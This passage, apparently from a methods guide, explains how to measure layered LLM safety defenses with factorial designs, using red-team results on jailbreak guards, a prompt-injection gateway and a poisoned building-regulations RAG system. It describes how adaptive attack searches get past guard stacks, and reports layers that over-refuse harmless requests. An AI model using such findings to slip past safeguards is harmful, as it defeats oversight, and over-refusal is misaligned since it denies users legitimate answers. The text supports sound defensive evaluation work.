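Luo and Han's other measurements show that real layers can depart from independence in both directions. The next table compares the measured residuals of combined layers with the product of the layers' separate residuals. It includes GuardReasoner, a fourth output guard that leaves a residual of 32.8 when used alone.

| Layers on | Product of separate residuals | Measured residual | Measured ÷ product |
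|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter, Prompt Guard 2 | 37.2 | 30.4 | 0.8 |
| Perplexity filter, GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 24.2 | 23.6 | 1.0 |
| Prompt Guard 2, GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 13.8 | 17.7 | 1.3 |
| All three input guards | 11.1 | 12.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama Guard, WildGuard | 9.6 | 16.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama Guard, WildGuard, GuardReasoner | 3.2 | 13.3 | 4.2 |
| All four output guards | 2.7 | 12.4 | 4.7 |

The perplexity filter and Prompt Guard do better together than independence predicts. A plausible reason is that the filter reacts to strange wording and Prompt Guard to signs of a jailbreak, so each catches attacks that the other tends to miss. Prompt Guard and GPT-OSS-Safeguard do worse together than predicted. Both gaps are roughly three times their standard errors if we treat the thousand or so outcomes behind each residual as independent. With this much data, we can't distinguish the pair in the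 second row from an independent pair.

The first pair also shows that percentages can mislead. With GPT-OSS-Safeguard off, the perplexity filter and Prompt Guard have an interaction of +1.8 points. Independent layers with the same separate residuals would have an interaction of +5.2, so +1.8 is a sign that the two complement each other. A tester who took every positive interaction as a sign of redundancy would instead conclude that they overlap slightly.

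The output guards get further from independence as the stack grows. Two of them let through 1.7 times as many attacks as expected from multiplying their individual miss rates, and all four let through 4.7 times as many. GuardReasoner stops two-thirds of attacks alone, but adding it to Llama Guard and WildGuard lowers the residual only from 16.3 to 13.3. A fractional design fitted in logarithms without interactions would therefore underestimate the full stack's residual whenever its forecast relied on configurations with few guards.

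Putting layers at different stages doesn't guarantee independence either. Prompt Guard with GPT-OSS-Safeguard on the input leaves 17.7%, and Llama Guard with WildGuard on the output leaves 16.3%. If the stages were independent, the two pairs together would leave 2.9%, but Luo and Han measured 5.4%. All four guards screen for harmful or manipulative text, so it isn't surprising that some prompts get past both stages.

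These gaps matter for any safety figure calculated by multiplying estimates for separate layers. *CivicShield* (2026), a proposal for protecting government chatbots, estimates that a gradually escalating attack would get past four of its layers with probabilities of 0.30, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.05. Their product is 0.045 percent. It also concedes that three of the layers depend on a similar understanding of meaning and may fail together. If every attack that got past the strongest layer also got past the others, the success rate would be 5 percent, over a hundred times the product. We can't determine from separate estimates for each layer where in that range the true figure lies.

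### How averaging creates apparent dependence

Two layers can look dependent even if neither affects the other. To make critical programs more reliable, software engineers had separate teams write several versions, hoping that the versions would fail independently. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

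Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this can happen without any contact between the teams. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on a given input. Some inputs are harder than others, so θ varies. For any one input, two independently written versions both fail with probability θ². Averaging over inputs gives

probability that both fail = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

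The first term is what a tester would get by multiplying the average failure rates. The variance is never negative, so multiplying underestimates how often both versions fail unless every input is equally hard. When one version fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail too.

Two versions can fail together far more often than multiplying their failure rates would suggest. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five possible inputs, where 99 percent of use involves an input that no version gets wrong. The average version fails 0.58 percent of the time. Multiplying that rate by itself gives a 0.003 percent chance that two versions both fail, but the correct figure is 0.37 percent, 110 times as much.

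Two different safety layers usually find different inputs hard. For this case, Littlewood and colleagues describe a more general model, due to Littlewood and Miller, in which each development method has its own θ:

probability that both fail = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the same inputs are hard for both layers and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. With a negative covariance, both layers fail together less often than they would if they were independent. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify assuming either negative covariance or independence for a real system without measuring the covariance.

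For example, suppose a red team tests two attacks, X and Y, against guards that fail independently within each attack. The first guard lets through 90 percent of X and 10 percent of Y, so its average is 50 percent. If the second guard has the same rates, the pair lets through 81 percent of X and 1 percent of Y, which averages 41 percent. If the second guard has the opposite rates, the pair lets through 9 percent of each. Multiplying the two guards' averages predicts 25 percent in both cases.

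Luo and Han's residuals are averages over five attacks, and the averaging may explain some of the departures from independence in the table. Llama Guard alone leaves 33.0 on average, but about 97 for SequentialBreak and an average of about 17 for the other four attacks. If WildGuard is also much weaker against SequentialBreak than against the rest, averaging could account for much of the gap between 9.6 and 16.3. The complementary pair of input guards would fit the opposite pattern, in which each guard is weaker against attacks that the other handles better. Among pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, Alotaibi and Ahmed found that differences in how easily the target model produces each kind of harmful answer explained 71 percent of the association.

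For an operator who faces the same mix of attacks, the overlap is real whatever its cause, and the residual is still 16.3. But the cause matters for choosing a design. If the guards are close to independent within each attack, a tester can take logarithms separately for each attack, estimate the layers' factors from a small fractional design, forecast the residual for that attack, and then average the forecasts across attacks. Averaging first would put the covariance back into the data as an interaction, and the fractional design would add it to another layer's effect.

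Splitting the data makes each estimate less precise. Luo and Han's thousand or so outcomes per configuration become 200 for each attack, and more configurations will have no successes. The requests within one attack also differ in difficulty, so some of the covariance will remain after the split. A tester can't calculate a separate success rate for each request from one or two outcomes. Alotaibi and Ahmed's logistic model instead adds a difficulty term for each request, shared by all the safeguards, and estimates how much these terms vary. Such a model needs the result of every attempt, so a tester who plans to use it has to keep those results as well as the success rates.

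## What is measured in each configuration: layers switched off, attackers who adapt, and refusals

The designs described so far compare results across rows of plus and minus signs. The comparison is fair only if a minus sign means the same thing in every row, the attacker tries equally hard in every row, and the judge always counts the same outcomes as successes. If any of these conditions fails, the difference between two rows no longer measures only the effect of the layers, and choosing better rows won't fix this.

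### What it means to switch a layer off

For Luo and Han's output guards, "off" is unambiguous, because removing a guard has the same effect as making it approve everything. "Off" is less clear when a pipeline sends only some inputs to a layer, because the tester must decide what happens to the inputs the missing layer would have judged.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş measured how much this decision matters in their group's gateway, which screens the tool calls of AI agents for prompt injection. Its early stages decide clear cases and send borderline inputs to a small neural classifier, the arbitrator. The gateway blocks any input that the arbitrator leaves unresolved. Of 25,000 test prompts, half of them malicious, 7,453 reached the arbitrator.

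Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş compared **deletion**, which switches the arbitrator off, with **substitution**, which leaves it in place but overwrites its verdict with a constant. The table shows how many decisions differ from the complete gateway's.

| Method | What happens to the arbitrator's inputs | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The gateway allows them unless a later check objects | 674 |
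| Deletion | They stay unresolved, so the gateway blocks most of them | 135 |
| Deletion | The gateway treats them as malicious, its normal fallback when the arbitrator is unavailable | 12 |
| Substitution | The verdict is always "malicious" | 12 |
| Substitution | The verdict is always "benign" | 140 |

All three deletions are reasonable interpretations of "off", yet the largest count is 56 times the smallest. In the first deletion, the arbitrator's inputs are no longer under review, so the rule that blocks unresolved inputs stops applying to them. A later check still blocks 6,767 of these 7,453 inputs and lets 686 through. The complete gateway releases 12 of those anyway, which leaves 674 changed decisions. A conventional test would count nearly all of these as detections by the arbitrator, although the blocking rule was mainly responsible for them.

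Substitution keeps the routing and the blocking rule in place, so it isolates the effect of the arbitrator's verdicts. The rule always blocks an input with a "malicious" verdict, and releases one with a "benign" verdict only if the input meets further conditions, which just 152 inputs do. The arbitrator can therefore change at most 152 decisions. All 152 inputs are attacks, so a perfect arbitrator would do no better than one that always returned "malicious".

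The arbitrator has so little influence because of its place in the pipeline. The earlier stages send it a stream that is 97 percent malicious, and most of its benign verdicts have no effect under the release conditions. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş replaced it with Prompt Guard 2, a much stronger classifier, only 16 decisions changed. Putting Prompt Guard 2 in the earlier semantic stage, which helps determine what reaches the arbitrator, changed 1,015 decisions.

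They also tried Prompt Guard 2 in both places, which completes a 2×2 factorial experiment. The gateway caught 80.7 percent of attacks with its original classifiers, 80.7 with the new arbitrator, 81.3 with the new semantic stage, and 75.9 with both. Upgrading the arbitrator made almost no difference with the old semantic stage but lowered the catch rate by 5.4 points with the new one. The new semantic scores met a release condition that the old scores never met, so the arbitrator's mistaken "benign" verdicts began to take effect.

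Deletion isn't always this misleading. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş built a second pipeline from public classifiers. About half of the inputs reaching its arbitrator were malicious, and the arbitrator could release many of them. In this pipeline, deletion changed 2,253 or 1,288 decisions, depending on how it was defined, and the two substitutions changed 1,288 and 721.

Routing creates another problem for a factorial design, which has to include rows where the router is off and the arbitrator is on. If nothing reaches the arbitrator in those rows, its effect there is zero by construction. If its effect is e when the router is on, then its main effect and its interaction with the router are both e ÷ 2, however well the two classifiers work together. In a resolution III fraction, that interaction would distort the estimate for some unrelated layer.

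For an operator who may remove a layer, the useful "off" setting is whatever the real system would do without it. Runs with a constant verdict instead test whether the layer's judgments matter at all. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş recommend reporting both kinds of run, along with the share of attacks among the inputs that reach the layer.

A layer marked "on" also needs to be checked to confirm that it works. *The Price of Safety* (2026) describes a test of four defenses for AI agents' memory. When the researchers wrapped the defenses around one another, one lost access to the stored memories and failed on every question. They noticed because the program crashed, and they fixed the fault before the reported runs. Without the crash, they could have mistaken the failure for a valid result, and testing each defense alone would not have revealed it.

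Some layers work only if the model behaves in the way they were designed for. *NRT-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents that operate a simulated control room, with three kinds of defense switched on or off. With the other two defenses at the same settings, switching on the guardrails lowered attack success by 16.7 points for GPT-5.4-mini but raised it by 9.8 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. A plausible explanation for the difference is that the guardrails react to structured output, such as a formal request for an action, while Claude Haiku 4.5 put more of its harmful turns into ordinary prose. If so, the guardrails often had nothing to act on when Claude Haiku 4.5 was the model.

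### The order of the layers

A design table records which layers are on but usually not their order. Order doesn't affect the outcome when several guards check the same finished answer and any of them can block it. It can matter when a layer rewrites the prompt, changes the model's behavior or determines what the next layer receives. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran their seven safeguards in one fixed order and regard the same components in another order as a different system.

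Testing the order of the layers as well makes the experiment much larger. Three layers have 8 configurations, but 16 if we also count the possible orders of the active layers. Seven layers have 128 configurations if we ignore order and 13,700 if we count it.

Statisticians also have designs for testing the order of components. *The Design of Order-of-Addition Experiments* (2017) traces them back to Fisher's test of a lady who said she could taste whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. There are m! ways to order m components, or 120 for five components, so researchers look for good fractions of the full set. According to *Efficient and Robust Block Designs for Order-of-Addition Experiments* (2025), the most common model assumes that the result depends only on which component of each pair comes first. For seven layers, this reduces 5,040 orders to 21 pairwise effects.

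Most testers can avoid differences due to layer order by keeping the deployed order in every configuration and skipping the layers that are off. The results then apply only to that order. If the order varies unnoticed, for example because the software runs layers in the sequence in which someone enabled them, differences between configurations will include the effects of order, and the design table will not show this.

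### Three ways to measure joint failure

The attack can vary between rows as well. Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three quantities that are easy to confuse when attackers adapt their prompts to the defense:

- **Shared vulnerability by behavior.** The attacker prepares separate prompts against each layer. Do the same harmful requests succeed against both?
- **Joint failure on one prompt.** Both layers receive the same prompt. Do they both let it through?
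- **Attack success against the assembled stack.** The attacker prepares prompts against the complete system. How often does the attack work?

None of these determines the others. Two layers may both be vulnerable on every request, yet each may catch the prompts that get past the other.

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three on seven safeguards around Vicuna. The safeguards were a filter for improbable text, a statistic that detects unusual tokens, a guard model, two probes that read the model's activations, a prompt that encourages refusal, and a voting layer that sends the model several scrambled copies of each prompt. They ran an automated search for prompts that would obtain 100 kinds of harmful answer, three times against each safeguard and three times against the undefended model. Against the undefended model, the search succeeded on 74 percent of requests.

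For the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the guard model, attack successes against the two safeguards had a correlation of 0.49 to 0.65. Two searches against the undefended model had an average correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards clearly exceeded that. A tester who attacks layers separately needs such a baseline before treating a correlation as evidence of a shared weakness.

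Testing layers on the same prompts also requires an undefended baseline. Alotaibi and Ahmed gave every safeguard the same 800 adversarial prompts. The text filter and one of the probes had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts. Both also had a correlation of 1 with the undefended model, which shows that they failed together only because they had no effect.

#### Predictions for the assembled stack

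With the guard model on, only 2 percent of attacks on the complete stack succeeded, which left little to compare, so Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the other six safeguards without it. 47 percent of requests had succeeded against all six when each was tested separately, and this was the predicted success rate for the six-layer stack. When they attacked that stack directly, 57 percent succeeded. The strongest of the six alone let through 65 percent.

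Alotaibi and Ahmed put the gap of ten points down to interactions between the layers, but randomness in the attack explains at least part of it. Each safeguard faced its own search, and the prediction counted a request only if all six searches succeeded. Suppose two layers do nothing. Each search then succeeds on 74 percent of requests, and with a correlation of 0.62 both succeed on

0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.67

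The prediction for this useless pair would be 67 percent, but the true rate is 74. Alotaibi and Ahmed similarly predicted 65 percent and measured 72 for the text filter and the token statistic, which blocked almost none of the adapted prompts. The shortfall grows when six searches must succeed instead of two.

A forecast from success rates does not have this problem. If the six safeguards are treated as independent, multiplying the undefended rate by their factors gives a forecast of 64 percent, which is too high. A factorial experiment also compares rates across configurations, so randomness in the search makes its estimates noisier but does not bias them.

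The results for harmless requests are stronger evidence of interaction, because nobody searches for adversarial versions of them. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, at least one of them refused 60 of 100 harmless requests. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused, and the count was the same in all three repetitions. Two of the safeguards change how the model generates its answer, and together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone.

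### Fixed prompts or a fresh attack

A tester has to decide before the experiment whether to reuse the same prompts in every configuration or search for new ones each time. The two approaches measure different effects.

Testing every configuration on the same fixed prompts makes comparisons precise, and it suits an operator who is mainly worried about people copying known attacks. Searching for new attacks in each configuration measures what happens when attackers adapt, so the measured effect of a layer includes the attackers' response to it.

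Two defenses can rank differently depending on whether they are tested with fixed or adaptive attacks. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two ways of training a model to resist attacks, known as BCT and ACT. On GPT-OSS-20B, fixed prompt injections succeeded 4.4 percent of the time against BCT and 29.6 percent against ACT. When the researchers trained an attacker against each defended model, the rates were 57.4 percent for BCT and 37.0 percent for ACT.

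Letting attackers adapt can also reverse the sign of an interaction. Suppose layers A and B each block every prompt in a fixed set. The residuals are 100 with no layers, 0 with A, 0 with B and 0 with both, so the interaction is +50. Either layer would seem to be enough, and the operator might drop one. But suppose an attacker who searches again for each configuration can always find a prompt that gets past A and another that gets past B, but never one that gets past both. The residuals are then 100, 100, 100 and 0, the interaction is −50, and the operator needs both layers.

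Fresh attacks are only comparable if every configuration gets the same amount of search. Alotaibi and Ahmed started each search against a safeguard from prompts already optimized against the undefended model, so the attacks on safeguards got more search in total. On a second model, Llama 2, attacks succeeded on 15 percent of requests without defenses and on 50 percent with the voting layer. Most of this 35-point difference came from better prompts, so it overstates the layer's simple effect. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave the undefended model the prompts found against the voting layer, it failed on 42 percent of them, compared with 53 percent behind the layer.

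*Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) treats the conditions more evenly. It runs the same search independently in each condition, with several random seeds, using 20 questions to find an attack. It then tests the best attack from each search on 60 other questions, so the reported rate doesn't depend on a prompt that just happened to work on the first 20.

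Even an equal search may find weaker prompts than the tester already has. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new attacks on AI agents, the new prompts sometimes succeeded less often than a standard fixed one, mostly against weak defenses. The search started from known attacks but could not return them unchanged. A tester who wants the strongest available attack can include the known prompts as candidates alongside the new ones in every configuration.

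The results also depend on the type of search used to find attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model let through 3 percent of attacks from their main search but 19 percent from a second one, in which a language model rewrote the requests. The second search tried only a thirtieth as many prompts. Against every other safeguard, the second search did worse than the main one, so a tester using either search alone would misjudge how much better the guard is than the rest.

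Fresh attack searches take a lot of resources, so testers may be tempted to run them in only part of an experiment. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested fixed attacks on 420 cases but adaptive attacks on only 40, because running every adaptive attack on all cases would have taken too many resources. Using fewer cases mainly reduces precision, as long as every configuration faces the same set. With 40 independent cases, the standard error of a success rate near 50 percent is about 8 percentage points.

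Using fresh attacks in some configurations and fixed prompts in others is worse, because it biases the effects. Suppose a tester runs eight configurations and uses an adaptive attacker only against the full stack, and this attacker raises the full stack's residual by 20 points. The full stack has a plus sign for every layer, so each layer looks 5 points (20 ÷ 4) less protective than it would if all configurations had faced the same fixed prompts.

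### What counts as a success

*Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) sorts attacks on AI agents into four outcomes: the model refuses, the model starts the harmful task but stops, the software around the model blocks the action, or the attack succeeds. The usual attack success rate counts the first three together as failures. A tester who records them separately can see, for example, that a blocking layer had no effect because the model refused before the layer had anything to block.

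The judge's errors can also differ between configurations. Alotaibi and Ahmed's automated judge declined to assess 240 of 8,003 answers, mostly after successful attacks. Counting those as failed attacks would have lowered the success rate without defenses from 74 to 66 percent. The rate with the guard model would have stayed at 3 percent, because the guard had blocked nearly everything before it reached the judge. The guard's apparent effect would therefore have shrunk from 71 to 63 percentage points.

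#### A factorial experiment with refusals

The largest differences arise when a defense can stop an attack by refusing to answer anyone. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) tests a system that answers questions about UK building regulations. The system retrieves passages from official documents and a graph of facts extracted from them, and a language model writes the answer. The attacker adds false documents to the collection.

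He tested three layers in all eight on/off combinations. The retrieval layer ranks passages lower if they don't come from an approved list of documents. The graph layer removes facts that contradict a table of correct values. The generation layer checks each sentence of the answer against its cited sources and withholds the answer if it can't confirm it.

The attacker targeted 72 of the 150 questions, and the system answered every question three times in each configuration. An attack counted as successful only if the answer left out the correct value, included the attacker's value and was not a refusal. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last column covers the 78 unattacked questions.

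| Layers on | Attack success | Refused | Correct, refusals count as wrong | Correct, among answers given | Correct, questions not attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 15.7 | 0.0 | 42.1 | 42.1 | 89.7 |
| Retrieval | 2.3 | 0.0 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 92.3 |
| Graph | 16.7 | 0.0 | 44.9 | 44.9 | 87.2 |
| Generation | 4.6 | 72.2 | 4.6 | 16.7 | 15.4 |
| Retrieval, graph | 1.9 | 0.9 | 84.3 | 85.0 | 91.0 |
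| Retrieval, generation | 0.0 | 76.9 | 19.4 | 84.0 | 32.1 |
| Graph, generation | 4.6 | 68.5 | 6.9 | 22.1 | 17.9 |
| all three | 0.0 | 79.6 | 16.7 | 81.8 | 23.1 |

By attack success alone, the best configurations are the full stack and the retrieval and generation pair, both at zero. The threshold set in advance required the defended rate to be at most half the undefended rate and no more than 10 percent. Six of the seven defended configurations meet it. The four with the generation layer do so by refusing 69 to 80 percent of attacked questions, and they also lose 58 to 74 percentage points of accuracy on unattacked questions. The retrieval layer alone cuts attack success to 2.3 percent, refuses nothing and gets the most answers right on both attacked and unattacked questions.

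The generation layer never reported that a source contradicted an answer. It withheld answers only because it couldn't find confirmation for them. The retrieval layer acted on where a document came from, so it didn't recognize false content either. A zero in the attack success column therefore doesn't mean the system detected the attack.

#### The same runs with different outcomes

The next table shows effects on four of these outcomes, calculated with the usual formula and given in percentage points. Negative numbers are good in the first column and bad in the others.

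| Effect | Attack success | Correct, refusals count as wrong | Correct, among answers given | Correct, questions not attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | −9.4 | +26.9 | +52.7 | +7.1 |
| Graph | +0.1 | +0.2 | +1.3 | −2.6 |
| Generation | −6.8 | −52.3 | −13.3 | −67.9 |
| Retrieval × generation | +4.7 | −14.6 | +10.9 | +3.8 |

The generation layer is almost three-quarters as effective as the retrieval layer at reducing attack success, but it lowers accuracy on every measure.

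The interaction between the two layers depends on how refusals are counted. If refusals count as wrong answers, the layers appear to interfere with each other. The retrieval layer adds 43.5 points alone but 14.8 beside the generation layer, which withholds many of the correct answers that the retrieval layer makes possible. If only the answers given are scored, the same runs make the layers appear to reinforce each other, since the retrieval layer adds 43.5 points alone and 67.3 beside the generation layer.

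Accuracy on answered questions is a poor basis for comparing these configurations, because each one answers a different set of questions. With all three layers on, the system answered 44 questions and got 36 right (81.8 percent), while with the retrieval layer alone it answered 216 and got 185 right. The ranking uses the measure that counts refusals as wrong, which is the better choice here. A chatbot should refuse requests for dangerous information, so its tester would need to measure correct answers on harmless requests instead.

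In a fractional design, the choice of outcome can lead to a wrong decision about a layer whose effect is aliased with an interaction between two others. Suppose He had run only the half fraction with the undefended system and the three pairs, which aliases the graph layer with the interaction between retrieval and generation. The graph layer has almost no effect in the full factorial, but here it would appear to lower attack success by 4.6 points. It would also appear to raise accuracy by 14.8 points if refusals are counted as wrong, but to lower it by 9.5 points if refusals are excluded. The other half fraction reverses all three signs.

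Neither outcome would have detected another of He's attacks, a set of forged notices announcing changes to the regulations. All 18 answers repeated the forged value and presented it as the current rule. Each also mentioned the correct value, usually as the old rule, so none counted as a successful attack, and many were marked correct. A reader who followed these answers would have used the wrong number. Reading a sample of answers from each configuration before finalizing the scoring rule might reveal such cases.

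Testers should record at least attack success and correct answers to harmless requests in every configuration. Measuring the second adds little work because it needs no search for adversarial prompts. Testers should also decide in advance how much loss of accuracy is acceptable. Otherwise they can easily pick the outcome afterwards that makes a favored layer look good.

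## Testing in stages: attempts per configuration, follow-up runs and confirmation

A tester has to divide the budget among configurations, attempts per configuration and later checks. George Box's rule of thumb was to spend no more than about a quarter of the budget on the first experiment, because its results usually show which runs would have been more useful.

### How precisely an experiment measures an effect

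Suppose N configurations get m attempts each. An attempt here is one scored outcome, which may take many queries. If a fraction p of attempts succeed, the rate measured in one configuration has variance p(1 − p) ÷ m. An effect is the difference between two averages, each over N ÷ 2 configurations, and the variances of the two averages add up. This gives

standard error of an effect = 2 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ (N × m))

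A 16-run design for eight layers, with 300 attempts per run, requires 4,800 attempts. If 20 percent of attempts succeed, each main effect has a standard error of 1.15 percentage points.

One-at-a-time testing would divide the same 4,800 attempts among nine configurations, the undefended system and each layer alone, with 533 attempts each. Each effect estimate compares only two configurations, so its standard error is √(2 × 0.16 ÷ 533), or 2.45 points. Giving the undefended system a larger share of the attempts lowers the standard error only to about 2.2 points. With equal shares, one-at-a-time testing would need 21,600 attempts to match the precision of the 16-run design.

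The formula also shows which effects are too small to detect with a given number of attempts. For a one-point effect to equal three standard errors, the 16-run design would need 57,600 attempts.

The comparison assumes that attempts are independent and interactions are negligible. If the layers interact, the two methods measure different effects. Suppose every attack succeeds on the undefended system and eight independent layers each stop 20 percent of attacks. Testing a layer alone measures an effect of 20 points with a standard error of 1.7. The 16-run design that includes the undefended system measures about 10 points with a standard error of 1.4. In this example, one-at-a-time testing is better at showing that a layer works at all, but it gives little information about what the layer adds to a stack.

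### Attempts that are not independent

Luo and Han sent 100 plain harmful requests to GPT-4o 15 times each, and 4.6 percent of the attempts succeeded. If the attempts had been independent, about half of the requests would have succeeded at least once, but only seven did. The model answered those seven about two-thirds of the time and almost always refused the other 93. The 1,500 attempts therefore estimate the average rate no more precisely than about 160 independent attempts would.

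Adding new requests helps more than repeating attempts on the same ones. Using the same requests in every configuration also helps, because differences in difficulty between requests then partly cancel out when the tester compares configurations.

Attack searches vary too, and all the prompts from one search share its luck. If success rates differ between searches with a standard deviation of τ, and a configuration gets s searches and m attempts in total, then

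variance of one configuration's rate = τ² ÷ s + p(1 − p) ÷ m

More prompts shrink only the second term. Suppose τ is 5 percentage points in the 16-run design. With one search and 300 attempts per configuration, the standard error of an effect is 2.75 points, compared with 1.15 if τ were zero. Even an unlimited number of prompts would only reduce it to 2.5. Splitting the 300 attempts into five searches of 60 reduces it to 1.6.

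A search costs more than an attempt. If one search costs as much as S attempts, the best number of attempts per search is √(S × p(1 − p)) ÷ τ. With S = 1,000 and the numbers above, that is about 250, after which the money is better spent on another search.

### Layers that are expensive to change

A tester can switch a filter off in seconds, but removing refusal training means training another model. Agricultural researchers had a similar problem because they could apply treatments such as irrigation only to large plots but could vary the seed within each one. They solved it with the **split-plot design**, which changes factors that are hard to change less often than those that are easy to change.

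Suppose a stack has refusal training and three filters. The tester trains two models with the refusal training and two without it, then attacks each model behind all eight combinations of filters. With 150 attempts in each of the 32 runs, the total is again 4,800.

Models trained in the same way still differ by chance. If their success rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, the effect of refusal training has a variance of

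4 × 3² ÷ 4 + 1.15² = 10.3

The first 4 comes from the formula for an effect and the second is the number of models. The standard error for the effect of refusal training is 3.2 points. For the effect of each filter it is still 1.15 points, because each filter is tested both on and off with the same models. The interactions between refusal training and the filters also have a standard error of 1.15 points, provided that the chance differences between models are the same whichever filters are on. The experiment can therefore show quite precisely whether training and a filter overlap, even if it measures the effect of training poorly.

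An analyst who treats the 32 runs as independent will report a standard error of 1.15 points for every effect, which is far too small for the effect of training. With only one model of each kind, the true standard error for that effect would be 4.4 points, and the analyst could not detect this from the data.

### Follow-up runs

If the first experiment leaves two effects aliased, the tester can add runs to separate them. The most thorough method is a **foldover**, which repeats the design with on and off reversed for every layer. For the three output guards, folding over either half fraction produces the other half. Each half gives an estimate for guard C. The average of the two estimates is guard C's true effect, −6.0, and half the difference between them is the AB interaction, 24.7.

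The second batch may run weeks after the first, and the target may have changed by then. Luo and Han point out that providers can apply stricter filters to accounts they have flagged for repeated violations, which is a risk for anyone sending thousands of attacks. In this foldover, a shift that lowers all the rates in the second batch equally would distort only the estimate of the three-layer interaction. Repeating one or two configurations from the first batch would show whether the rates had shifted.

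A foldover doubles the number of runs, and for some designs it adds no new configurations. In the eight-run design for four layers, every run has an even number of layers on, so reversing all the signs gives the same eight runs. The tester can instead reverse the signs for one layer, which gives the other eight configurations, or run only half of those eight, which is called a **partial foldover**.

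A good choice for that half is the four configurations with exactly three layers on, which an operator needs anyway to decide which layer to drop. They also help separate AC from BD, whose sum was estimated at +12.9 in the earlier example with the invented layer D. If we assume there are no three-layer interactions, the 12 runs give 5.1 for AC and 7.9 for BD. The true values are 2.9 and 10.0, so the split is rough but correctly shows BD as the larger interaction. On the log scale, where D doesn't interact with anything, the same 12 runs give estimates of almost exactly zero for all of D's interactions.

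#### Choosing a run to settle a decision

Meyer, Steinberg and Box (1996), in *Follow-Up Designs to Resolve Confounding in Multifactor Experiments*, proposed choosing the extra runs by computer. The analyst lists the models that could explain the first results and calculates how probable each one is. The computer then predicts the outcome of every candidate set of runs under each model and selects the set for which the predictions of the more probable models differ most.

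In a small example, a tester has run the half fraction with I = +ABC and wants to know whether guard C is worth keeping. Two simple models fit the four results exactly. Model 1 has no interactions, and C raises the residual by 18.7 points. In model 2, C has no effect, and A and B overlap by 18.7 points.

| Candidate run | Forecast of model 1 | Forecast of model 2 | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| no guards | 65.5 | 84.2 | 100 |
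| A, B | −3.3 | 15.4 | 16.3 |
| A, C | 51.7 | 33.0 | 29.5 |
| B, C | 47.9 | 29.2 | 25.4 |

The forecasts differ by 18.7 points in every row, so the tester could use any of these runs to choose between the models. The undefended run is needed anyway, and its result is closer to model 2's forecast. But that forecast is still off by 15.8 points, exactly the amount C removes alone, so C has some effect.

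For the decision about C, the most useful extra run has A and B on and C off. Comparing it with the full stack shows that C removes 0.9 points when both other guards are on. A tester who plans to run A and B anyway can now drop C, which needs one extra configuration instead of the three needed to finish the foldover. All four runs were equally informative in the model comparison, so the tester had to choose between them based on the decision about C.

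### Screening layers in groups

With dozens of candidate layers, even a Plackett–Burman design may require too many runs. In **group screening**, the tester switches several layers on and off together. The tester runs a small design on the groups, drops those that seem to have no effect, and tests the members of the remaining groups one by one. Woods and Lewis trace the idea to pooled blood tests, in which a laboratory mixes several people's samples and tests individuals only if the mixture is positive.

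In **sequential bifurcation**, the tester chooses groups of layers based on earlier results. The first two runs have all layers off and all layers on. If their results differ by more than a set threshold, the tester splits the layers into two groups and does a run with only the first group on, which shows how much of the difference each group accounts for. The tester drops groups below the threshold and keeps splitting the rest until only single layers remain. If only one of eight layers has an effect and there is no noise, five runs are enough to find it.

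Every run in this procedure has the first few layers in the list on and the rest off. The credit a layer gets therefore depends on the order of the list, as it does whenever credit is assigned by adding layers one at a time. With the three guards in the order A, B, C and a threshold of 5 points, the run with A and B leaves 16.3, so C gets credit for only 0.9 points and drops out. If the order is C, B, A, guard C gets credit for 15.8 points and all three guards pass.

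Woods and Lewis describe a version that pairs each run with its mirror image so that two-layer interactions cancel. For C, averaging −0.9 and −15.8 gives about −8.4, closer to the main effect of −6.0.

#### Do all safety layers push in the same direction?

Sequential bifurcation and the original form of group screening both assume that no two factors act in opposite directions. If one layer in a group lowers attack success by 10 points and another raises it by 10, the group seems to do nothing and the tester drops both.

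The assumption is safe for layers that can only block, but much less safe for defenses that change the model. In *One Risk Down, Another Up*, Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025) tested whether defenses against one risk affect others. They examined 32 models with defenses aimed at safety, fairness or privacy, and left out external filters. Of 166 comparisons on risks the defense did not target, 83 showed a significant increase and 45 a significant decrease.

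The measure closest to attack success is what the researchers call misuse, the share of harmful instructions that the model doesn't refuse. In controlled experiments, they applied each of four fairness and privacy defenses separately to three small models. Of the twelve resulting models, four were significantly more open to misuse than before, six were significantly less open to it, and two showed no significant change.

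A defense can raise misuse on one model and lower it on another, so a tester can't assume that the direction found on one model will hold for the next. NPO, a privacy defense that trains a model to forget certain data, raised misuse from 37 to 50 percent on Llama-3.2-1B. Relative to each model's starting level, it lowered misuse by 12 percent on Llama-3.1-8B and by 16 percent on Gemma-2-2B.

Any fine-tuning might have weakened the refusals, so Meng and colleagues checked four cases by training the same models on math problems with a similar budget as a control. On the smallest model, the control lowered misuse by 6 percent, so the increase after NPO seems to come from the defense. On Gemma, a fairness defense raised misuse by 56 percent and the control raised it by 20 percent.

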